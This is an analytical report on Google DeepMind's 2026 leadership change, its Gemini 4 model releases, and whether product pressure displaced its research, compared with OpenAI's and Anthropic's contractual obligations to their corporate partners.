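Most of the lab's staff learned of the change as it became public. At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told them that their daily work would stay the same. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. Google declined to discuss the changes with Reuters. The importance of the move depends on which teams were involved. Moving recruiters would be mostly administrative, while moving staff who assess how people might misuse a model would take some authority out of the lab.

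### Competing accounts of the change

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that losing its own chief executive brought the lab further into Google. One called this a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Cai also says the changes further reduced DeepMind's autonomy, as Google had been doing since 2014. Some of the leaders who left had protected staff whose research had no direct connection to Gemini, and Google did not immediately explain what would happen to those teams.

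Albergotti's two sources, who knew Hassabis's thinking, said nobody had pushed him out. By their account, he had been giving up responsibility for Gemini for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. He was happier talking about Isomorphic and using AI for science. Peers went further in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, arguing that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day.

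Sources disagree about what the change meant, but they largely agree that Hassabis had already left the management of Gemini to others. Two people told Reuters that he had handed it to his deputies soon after launching the project in 2023, and five said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis wrote in his letter that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". An engineer told Nolan he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

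Hassabis may well have left willingly, and the lab may well have lost autonomy as a result. People close to him may want his exit to look dignified, but the gradual handover makes their account believable. His reasons matter less than who replaced him. Hassabis had founded the lab, tried for years to make it independent, and opposed some projects that might have brought Alphabet more revenue, according to an earlier Reuters investigation. His allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind almost as long, but Pichai had already put him in charge of spreading its models through Google's products.

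Google denied that power was moving to California. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Even if so, the main decisions could still be made in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu has lived since 2025. One of Cai's sources said that some leaders in London had already lost influence over Gemini after he moved. The engineers' claim therefore looks right for Gemini, although most of the shift seems to have happened before August. There is much less evidence either way for the rest of the lab's research.

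The formal line of authority changed less than the headlines implied, because Hassabis had also worked under Pichai, who could always have replaced him. But overruling a founder with a Nobel Prize would have been risky for Pichai, and a senior vice president he promoted himself is easier to direct.

### Gemini 4

Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google presented it as a model for programming, office work and defence against cyberattacks. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use it at first, and that Google took part in the American government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Mills also noted a Bloomberg story that some employees had found the model disappointing in internal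 tests. Google called the story inaccurate.

Programmers and businesses got access to Argon on 13 October. Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode in Search, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's engineers evidently used it too. The company said teams using Argon in its programming tool, Antigravity, submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to withdraw nearly a third less code.

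By 18 November, Google had released three more models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. The table gives launch results for three of the four Gemini 4 models, taken from three Artificial Analysis articles: *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a later one on Carbon, and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Model | Announced | First users | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
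| Argon | 30 September | Selected partners | 53 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Carbon | 28 October | Selected users | 59 | First |
| Neon | 18 November | Public | 61 | Third |

Artificial Analysis used a new version of its index for Carbon and Neon, so their scores are not comparable with Argon's. But Argon's improvement over Google's earlier models is clear enough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model, scored only 30 on the version used for Argon.

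Carbon led for less than three weeks. By the time Neon came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were both ahead. Google had caught up with the leading group but had not regained the clear lead many people thought it had with Gemini 3.

The improvement in coding matters more, given how the year had gone. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Carbon 59 on its test of coding agents, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it gave Carbon 55 and Opus 58. Both scores had dropped by about four points, probably because the test had changed, but the gap was still three points. Neon scored 59 in November, one point ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

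A one-point lead is too small to mean much. These tests also pair each model with its own company's programming tool, so a better tool can make up for a weaker model. Still, Google had been about six months behind on coding in August, and by November it was roughly level with Anthropic on this test. Neon was also cheaper, at an average of $6.86 per coding task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

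On the general index, Neon beat Carbon by only one point, but it took about 21 minutes per task instead of 36. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Speed and price matter a great deal to a lab that supplies a chatbot and a programming tool. Kavukcuoglu has said that Neon excites him more than the other new models because of its balance of price and performance, and that it had set records for daily use in Antigravity and the Gemini app, but he would not give numbers.

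### Kavukcuoglu's explanation for the recovery

In an interview published in late November, Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement had helped make the models better and the releases faster. *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives a detailed account. Kavukcuoglu said Google would never give up human oversight entirely, because it could lose control of a superintelligent system. He also called AGI the lab's "north star", but admitted that it had no settled definition.

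Figures from Google's safety report on Argon help show what he meant. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. This is far from recursive self-improvement, which Cai defines as AI improving itself with no human help, but it could easily shorten the time between releases.

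It also gave the lab its own reason to fix Gemini's coding. A model that writes better software is easier to sell to programmers and can help researchers build the next model, and Brin had been pushing for both.

The new structure deserves only limited credit for Gemini 4. Google was already training the model before the reorganisation, and Hassabis mentioned its progress in his letter. Kavukcuoglu said that the lab had identified the investments it needed six or seven months before the interview, which would be April or May. Hassabis was still chief executive then, although Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of model development. Kavukcuoglu also said that the departures had not affected the lab's operations. The autumn releases support that claim for the short term, but Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had helped to lead the work behind them, so the releases are little evidence of how the lab will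 do without the three.

Google still has to earn back what it is spending on AI. Alphabet planned to invest as much as $205 billion in AI in 2026, more than twice its total capital spending in 2025. Its market value fell by nearly $500 billion in one day in October because the plan alarmed investors. Executives at the lab hope the new models will win back users and raise revenue, while investors worry that AI is shrinking Google's search business.

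## Whether product work displaced general-intelligence research

When people say that Google's products diverted DeepMind from AGI, they may mean that products took its researchers and chips, changed which research it chose, reduced what it published, or slowed its progress towards AGI. Some of these claims can be true without the others, since a lab could stop publishing and still get closer to AGI. How true they are also differs between the years before ChatGPT and the years since.

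### Researchers and chips

Product work probably took up a small share of DeepMind's resources before late 2022. The lab never published a figure, but the author counts on its papers allow a rough estimate. The paper on cooling commercial buildings has 14 authors from DeepMind, and the one on Google Maps has 13. Ten projects of that size at once would have occupied about 14% of the lab's roughly 1,000 staff. The true share could be higher, because papers often leave out engineers, or lower, because some authors joined a project for only a few months. These projects also needed far fewer chips than training a large language model does.

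Gemini changed this. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, quotes a former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is one person's account, but it fits the lab's main work since then. The transfer of the Gemini app and the developer tools to the lab is weaker evidence of displacement, because Google moved the existing product teams with them. This made researchers a smaller share of the staff without taking any of them off research.

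The best staff counts come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind's staff in these jobs has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. The number of such people the lab hired for each one who left fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about two in summer 2026. But Zeki counted people by job, so a research scientist who works on the chatbot's tone counts the same as one who studies how machines could plan.

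Zeki also compared the specialisms of people who joined and left over the latest 12 months. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, while the lab gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science. The first result is a loss of share, although Nolan calls it a net loss. If two people joined for each one who left, the lab lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31 for every 100 leavers. Gemini clearly did not push out all other specialists. Competitors' hiring preferences may explain much of the pattern, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of the leavers.

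There is less evidence about chips, because Google does not publish how it allocates them. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is doing badly, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Gemini was doing badly in the summer of 2026, so teams working on other things had reason to worry, though nobody has shown how much computing power they lost.

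### The end of the AlphaFold team

The strongest evidence for displacement is what happened to the team behind AlphaFold, the protein program for which Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the lab had broken up the team and reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, some moved to projects built around Gemini and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs.

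Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler joined "Code Strike", a Google team formed to improve Gemini's coding, before leaving for Anthropic. Jumper had won a Nobel Prize for work on proteins, and Google assigned him to help it catch up with other companies' programming tools, a clear example of a commercial problem changing what a researcher does.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science work, told the Financial Times that for nine years its strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in many fields and eventually to automate parts of their work. Google's main AI product therefore now shapes the science programme, which used to be the part of the lab furthest from products, though this may turn out to be the better plan.

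Sources disagree about how many AlphaFold researchers have left DeepMind. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper had gone, while the Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter of the lab's full-time authors on the original AlphaFold papers had. The two counts cover different groups, and Zeki may have counted moves to Isomorphic Labs as departures.

Scientists outside the lab were fairly relaxed about the team's breakup. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, said the lab had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" DeepMind said many of the moves were more than a year old, so they were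 not all a response to Gemini's troubles in 2026. Still, the lab could have kept the team busy, since Moult listed related unsolved problems, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work.

AlphaFold is also an odd example of general-intelligence research, because it only predicts the structures of molecules. If large language models lead to AGI, moving AlphaFold's researchers to Gemini brought them closer to DeepMind's founding aim. The lab's original plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to "solve everything else", and Google's needs seem to have drawn people away from the second part more clearly than from the first.

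AlphaFold is good evidence that product work did not displace research before ChatGPT. DeepMind started the project in 2018 and had largely succeeded by 2020, though no Google product needed the result. Its duties to Google cannot have been very heavy if they left room for such a project. This doesn't show that the lab would start one like it today, when it has to release a competitive model every few months.

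### Research that continued after 2023

Several older lines of research continued after the merger. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended AlphaFold's predictions to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The lab released its code and let academic researchers use the trained model. Work on mathematics also continued, first with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry and then with AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's website lists current models for forecasting weather and for predicting the effects of changes in DNA.

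The same page presents Genie 3, a "world model" that generates interactive environments. A world model predicts how a scene will change when someone acts in it, so an AI agent could use one to practise tasks without a real robot or a hand-built game. MuZero also learned a model of its surroundings, but only for one game at a time. An agent that must cope with unfamiliar places plausibly needs something like Genie, which makes Genie better evidence than AlphaFold that AGI research continued outside work on the chatbot.

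Robotics work at the lab seems to have grown. Zeki found that the lab was gaining robotics specialists, and Google DeepMind published a post on robotics in Europe in June 2026. This work is not pure research either, since robots may become a business for Google.

The list of projects on the lab's website rules out the claim that Google made the lab drop everything except Gemini. But it doesn't show whether each project had five people or a hundred, and it leaves out projects that never started.

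### Limits on publication

The change since 2022 is easiest to document in publishing, though Google may have been slowing some papers even earlier. ArnoldIT's 2021 blog post *What Can Slow Down the GOOG?* repeats a news report that attributed a fall in Google's AI papers to legal reviews. The company published 925 in 2019, 962 in 2020 and 618 by October 2021, a pace of about 770 a year. These figures are second-hand and cover all of Google, so they are very weak evidence about DeepMind.

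In 2023 Google adopted a policy of releasing AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post.

Two years later, on 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported new limits at Google DeepMind itself. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists. They described these measures:

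- The lab held back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.
- Researchers needed several approvals before they could publish.
- Managers blocked some papers altogether, including ones that revealed sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors, as ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports.

Three former DeepMind scientists said the lab was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or show where Gemini was weaker than models such as GPT-4, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

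The scientists were anonymous, but there were seven of them and the company confirmed that its policies were changing, so the basic claim looks sound. One reported motive was to keep useful methods secret from competitors, which any lab might do, whoever owned it. The other, suppressing a fair test because a product did badly, is worse because it leaves other researchers with a less accurate picture of what AI systems can do.

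The Chinchilla paper is an example of the research the rules could hold back. It showed every competitor how to get a better model for the same money, so it would have been an obvious candidate for the embargo under the later policy.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of papers. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a public research database, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model" or "transformer". Each institution got credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with one Google author out of four counted as a quarter of a paper for Google. Google and DeepMind together had 969 papers by this method. Their output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, more than that of most other institutions in the study.

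Strauss and colleagues suggest that competitive secrecy and the lab's move into products both contributed. This is reasonable, but output also fell at Microsoft and at three of the six universities in the study. The universities had no commercial product like Gemini to protect, so something else must explain part of the decline, perhaps a change in the field or gaps in the database. The count also combines DeepMind with the rest of Google and excludes work that does not mention generative AI, which would include much of DeepMind's science. The count supports the scientists' account but does not show how many papers the new rules stopped.

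Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be right, but the reported embargo concerned generative AI, and Google has less commercial reason to hide a result in biology.

### AlphaEvolve as a test case

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, makes it harder to separate product work from research. It uses Gemini to write and improve computer programs, and the lab has applied it to Google's computing systems and to open problems in mathematics.

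Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. A user supplies a first program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes a scoring function, a piece of code that tests any candidate program and returns a number.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
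3. Gemini models propose changes. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.
4. The system runs each new program on tests of increasing difficulty and drops the ones that do badly early on.
5. It stores the new programs with their scores. When it chooses which to develop next, it favours high scores but also keeps a variety of approaches, so that the search doesn't settle too soon on one idea.

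The loop then repeats, often for thousands of proposals. Language models make many mistakes, but here a bad suggestion just gets a low score. The selection also matters, since the results were clearly worse when the researchers made the models start from the same first program every time.

Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and that spare capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

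score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would use half of each on machine A, and 20% of the free processing capacity and 80% of the free memory on machine B:

- A scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3
- B scores −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25

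The job goes to A. On B it would have left a lot of processing capacity with hardly any memory to go with it.

The table gives this result beside some of the others that Novikov and colleagues report.

| Task | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulation, then measurements across Google's data centres |
| A calculation used in training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% | Real TPUs, with half the cases kept for testing |
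| A circuit in a future TPU | Removed unnecessary bits | Chip designers confirmed that it still worked |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | An exact method |
| More than 50 open mathematical problems | Matched the best known answer in about 75% and beat it in about 20% | Published solutions |

The data-centre result is probably worth the most money. If half of Alphabet's $91.4 billion of capital spending in 2025 went to machines of the kind Borg manages, 0.7% of that half would be about $320 million. Though only a rough guess, this is far more than the cooling system could plausibly have saved in its early years.

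The 23% speedup cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of training. The saving in engineers' time may matter as much. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days instead of several months, although Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement from the same week, gives "weeks" instead of months.

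The chip result made little practical difference at first, because other design software found the same simplification later in the process. By 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was regularly using the system to help design TPUs. It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, one of Google's databases, writes to storage.

The mathematical results are real advances, though many are small. The matrix method was the first improvement in its setting since 1969, and it also works for larger matrices split into blocks. AlphaEvolve also found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a much broader set of trials, and notes that other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well computers can approximate solutions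 to certain hard problems.

AlphaEvolve produced both the scheduling formula and the matrix method, with a different starting program and scoring function for each. Whether it counts as product work or research depends on how people use it. It also helps the lab by making Google's next models cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues found that the system did better with stronger language models, so the money Google spent on improving Gemini for customers also helped mathematicians.

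The distinction also appears in who did the work. The white paper has 18 authors, all at Google DeepMind. The 2026 post credits the same 18 with developing AlphaEvolve and names another five who helped to expand it, 13 who worked on its user interface, and 13 who worked on giving customers access. The last two groups total 26 people, more than the 18 credited with developing it. The post describes those 26 as collaborators of the original team, and at least some work in other parts of Google. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release in July 2026. DeepMind seems to have invented a general tool and then had a lot of help selling it, which is roughly what its founders might have hoped for from Google.

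AlphaEvolve is a less certain step towards AGI. A person has to choose the problem and write the scoring function, so the method doesn't work where success is hard to measure automatically. The language models also don't learn permanently from the programs they improve. But a system that speeds up the training of its own successor is a modest case of AI improving AI, which Google's leaders now consider important. AlphaEvolve is a single success that the lab had good reason to publicise, so we can't infer from it how often product work and research fit together this well.

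AlphaEvolve fits the pattern in publishing too. Its scheduling formula had been running in Google's data centres for over a year before Google DeepMind described the method, whereas in 2017 DeepMind published its fast version of WaveNet seven weeks after the product launch. The AlphaEvolve description was detailed and came only six weeks after the Financial Times story, and outsiders soon built open versions such as OpenEvolve. The longer wait may only reflect the time needed to turn an early version into a general system, but a policy of using findings first and publishing them later would also explain it.

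### Whether AGI came closer

No one can measure how quickly a lab is approaching AGI, so this part of the dispute depends on what one thinks AGI requires. Before late 2022, product work probably did little to speed or slow DeepMind's progress, because it used a modest share of the lab's people and most of it taught them little about general intelligence. Selling to Google may have helped much more, by giving the lab money and computers.

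Since 2023 most of the disagreement has been about language models. If large multimodal models are the main route to AGI, then Gemini is general-intelligence research on a scale the old DeepMind could never have afforded, and its customers help pay for the chips. The lab's leaders talk as if this is true. A memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) refers to "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI". They would have reason to say this even if they had doubts, but the argument is good, because a system that can write software, answer questions about a video and help with a proof is much closer to the founders' aim than one that plays Go.

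If AGI needs something quite different from language models, the turn to Gemini could have set DeepMind back. Hassabis was a little disappointed in early 2023 that "brute force" had worked best, and people with other ideas have since left. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and spent nearly 13 years at the lab, now runs his own company. Genie and robotics give Google some protection if language models fall short, but Google has clearly committed much more to Gemini.

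Even if Gemini is the right route to AGI, product priorities can interfere with research. Coding is the best example. One engineer said Google had neglected it in 2025 in favour of search and chat. Better coding models would have helped researchers build the next model, so the neglect may have slowed AGI research as well as sales. The setback was probably a matter of months, since Albergotti put Google's models about six months behind the best at coding in August 2026.

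Jeff Dean's comments on leaving Google also support a limited form of the complaint. According to Axios, he told the New York Times that his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, and suggested that this would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries than a public company could. Dean had led Gemini and had no obvious grudge, since Google invested in his company. But founders usually say their new company will be freer than the old one.

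### The complaint that DeepMind did too little

Some people have made the opposite criticism, that DeepMind neglected Google's business. One person who had dealt with the lab told reporters in 2025 that it had produced "exquisite toys". According to Scientific American, giving AlphaFold away also caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

This criticism is partly fair for the years before ChatGPT. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, it let its trading project fade away, and its known improvements to Google's products were useful but not transformative. But DeepMind was not the main reason Google lacked a chatbot in 2022, because Google had built LaMDA without DeepMind and held it back. The complaint is also indirect evidence that product work had not displaced research early on, since critics would probably not have accused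 the lab of making toys if product work had already taken it over.

The complaint that DeepMind ignored Google's needs is much harder to make about the period since 2023. Google DeepMind supplies the models behind Search, the Gemini app and much else. It missed releases in 2026, but the staff who described 60-hour weeks were evidently trying to meet Google's needs.

### What competition would have done without Google

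An independent DeepMind would probably have turned to products too. Frontier models cost so much that the company would have needed either customers or a backer far richer than Reid Hoffman. OpenAI and Anthropic, which no technology company owns outright, also sell chatbots and programming tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish more than Google. Fox Business reported limits on research releases at both OpenAI and Google. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with 64 papers and Anthropic with 62 over the whole period, including research posts on the companies' websites, compared with 969 for Google. The comparison is unfair because both companies are much smaller and younger than Google, but it does not support the idea that DeepMind would have kept publishing openly if it had left Google.

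Some of the pressure to compete may have come from Hassabis himself. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning that "it distorts DeepMind's mission". If that criticism is fair, this pressure would have existed even if he had left Google.

Competition is only part of the explanation. An independent lab would have had no search traffic to protect and might have taken coding seriously sooner, but it would also have had less money for weather models and fusion. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well in AI without it. That gives Google DeepMind more room for research that doesn't make money, but it also lets Google put its other businesses ahead of the lab's best model.

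## What OpenAI and Anthropic owe their corporate partners

OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on large technology companies for money and computing power, but they get both by contract, and none of these companies owns them. OpenAI's main partner is Microsoft, and Anthropic's main partners are Amazon and Google. The two labs have promised to buy very large amounts of cloud computing from their partners, give them a share of revenue, and let them use or sell the labs' models. No published term requires either lab to build a product because a partner wants it, whereas Google can assign Google DeepMind such work at any time.

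### OpenAI's early deals with Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit lab that aimed to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's only cloud provider. According to Microsoft (2019), OpenAI also agreed to move its services to Azure and to make Microsoft its "preferred partner" for bringing new technology to market.

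The joint work on Azure was the part of the deal closest to product work for a partner, because OpenAI had to help improve a product Microsoft sold. But OpenAI needed very large computers for its own research, so it would probably have wanted to do most of this work anyway.

OpenAI hoped its deal with Microsoft would let it avoid building products. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, wrote that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus", as GamesIndustry.biz reported. He planned instead to license some of OpenAI's technology and let Microsoft lead its sales. Hassabis has described the sale of DeepMind in much the same way. Brockman's plan did not last long. OpenAI opened its own commercial service for programmers in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

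In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model behind the service for programmers. Other companies could pay OpenAI to send requests to GPT-3, but only Microsoft could take the model itself and build it into products. OpenAI then worked with GitHub, which Microsoft owns, on Copilot, a programming assistant that came out in 2021, though no published term required it to.

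When Microsoft extended its investment in January 2023, OpenAI announced that Azure would remain the only cloud provider for all its research and products. Microsoft would also spend more on supercomputers to speed up what OpenAI called its "independent research". Microsoft had no published right to choose that research, but it had some influence because OpenAI could do only as much as Azure's computers allowed. In January 2025 Microsoft settled for a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let OpenAI use other providers if Microsoft declined to supply that capacity.

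### The October 2025 terms

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of its new agreement with Microsoft the same day.

Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that counted as AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. These methods did not include a model's design, its parameters or the code for running and fine-tuning it, so Microsoft could keep running and adapting OpenAI's finished models after it lost access to the methods for developing new ones.

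The expert panel was an important change because OpenAI alone could previously decide when it had reached AGI, and that decision might have ended or altered Microsoft's rights. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). DeepMind's reported ethics board would have had little to control until AGI existed, but OpenAI could use the possibility of a declaration as leverage in negotiations over ordinary revenue.

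OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above what leading models then needed. A few days later Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder whom Microsoft had hired in 2024, announced a Microsoft team to build superintelligence.

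### Looser terms in 2026

According to index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services. The deal tested what was left of Azure's exclusivity. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft (2026) maintained that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the service handles each request without a record of earlier ones. OpenAI and Amazon were planning a service that would keep a record of earlier steps, which helps an agent with a long task, so contracts worth tens of billions of dollars depended on this fine technical distinction.

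The two companies rewrote their agreement again in April. Microsoft (2026) listed these terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.
- Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total that neither company disclosed.
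- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The new terms also removed the possibility that Microsoft would sue OpenAI over the Amazon deal, index.vn reported in a separate article. The site puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue, so Microsoft gets $4 from a $20 ChatGPT subscription until OpenAI reaches the cap. Quartz (2026) notes that these payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The expert panel has therefore lost most of its financial importance. It may still decide when Microsoft loses access to the research methods, which the April announcement does not mention.

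Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for ending its own payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in a memo that month that the partnership "limits enterprise reach". Microsoft's contract was hindering sales that OpenAI wanted, rather than pushing a reluctant lab to sell more.

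By then Microsoft had a lot to lose from a quarrel with OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than Xbox did. DeepMind never had this kind of leverage, because its revenue comes from Alphabet itself.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a strong emphasis on AI safety. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, US law required it to publish a prospectus, which gives far more detail about its partnerships than OpenAI or DeepMind has released.

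Anthropic's largest obligation to its partners is to buy cloud computing. The table uses the November figures from an amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Partner | Minimum spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

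Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computers. If it spent $10 billion less than the minimum with Google, for example, it would generally have to pay Google the difference. It can cancel an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

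These promises have grown quickly. Early in 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* gave a total less than a third as large, though for a shorter period. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more Google TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, some of it directly from Google, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion.

Google's contract with Anthropic, which averages about $16.5 billion a year, also affects Google DeepMind, because it commits Google to supplying a competitor while Google is short of chips for its own models. Anthropic has a legal claim to the capacity it has bought, but Google DeepMind has no published claim of this kind and depends on how Alphabet's managers divide the chips.

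### Investments with conditions

Google and Amazon are also among Anthropic's largest investors, and some of their money depends on its results. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic can ask for the extra money if it meets conditions on computing contracts and targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can delay the payments tied to the revenue targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount that Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion.

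Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares in April and promised to invest up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity.

Google rewards Anthropic for earning more, and Amazon rewards it for reaching agreed levels of computing capacity. Neither condition specifies a product. Anthropic could meet Google's revenue target with a programming tool, a chatbot or a product not yet invented. But a revenue target favours work that sells, so a lab that wanted to spend two years on research with no customers would find this money harder to get.

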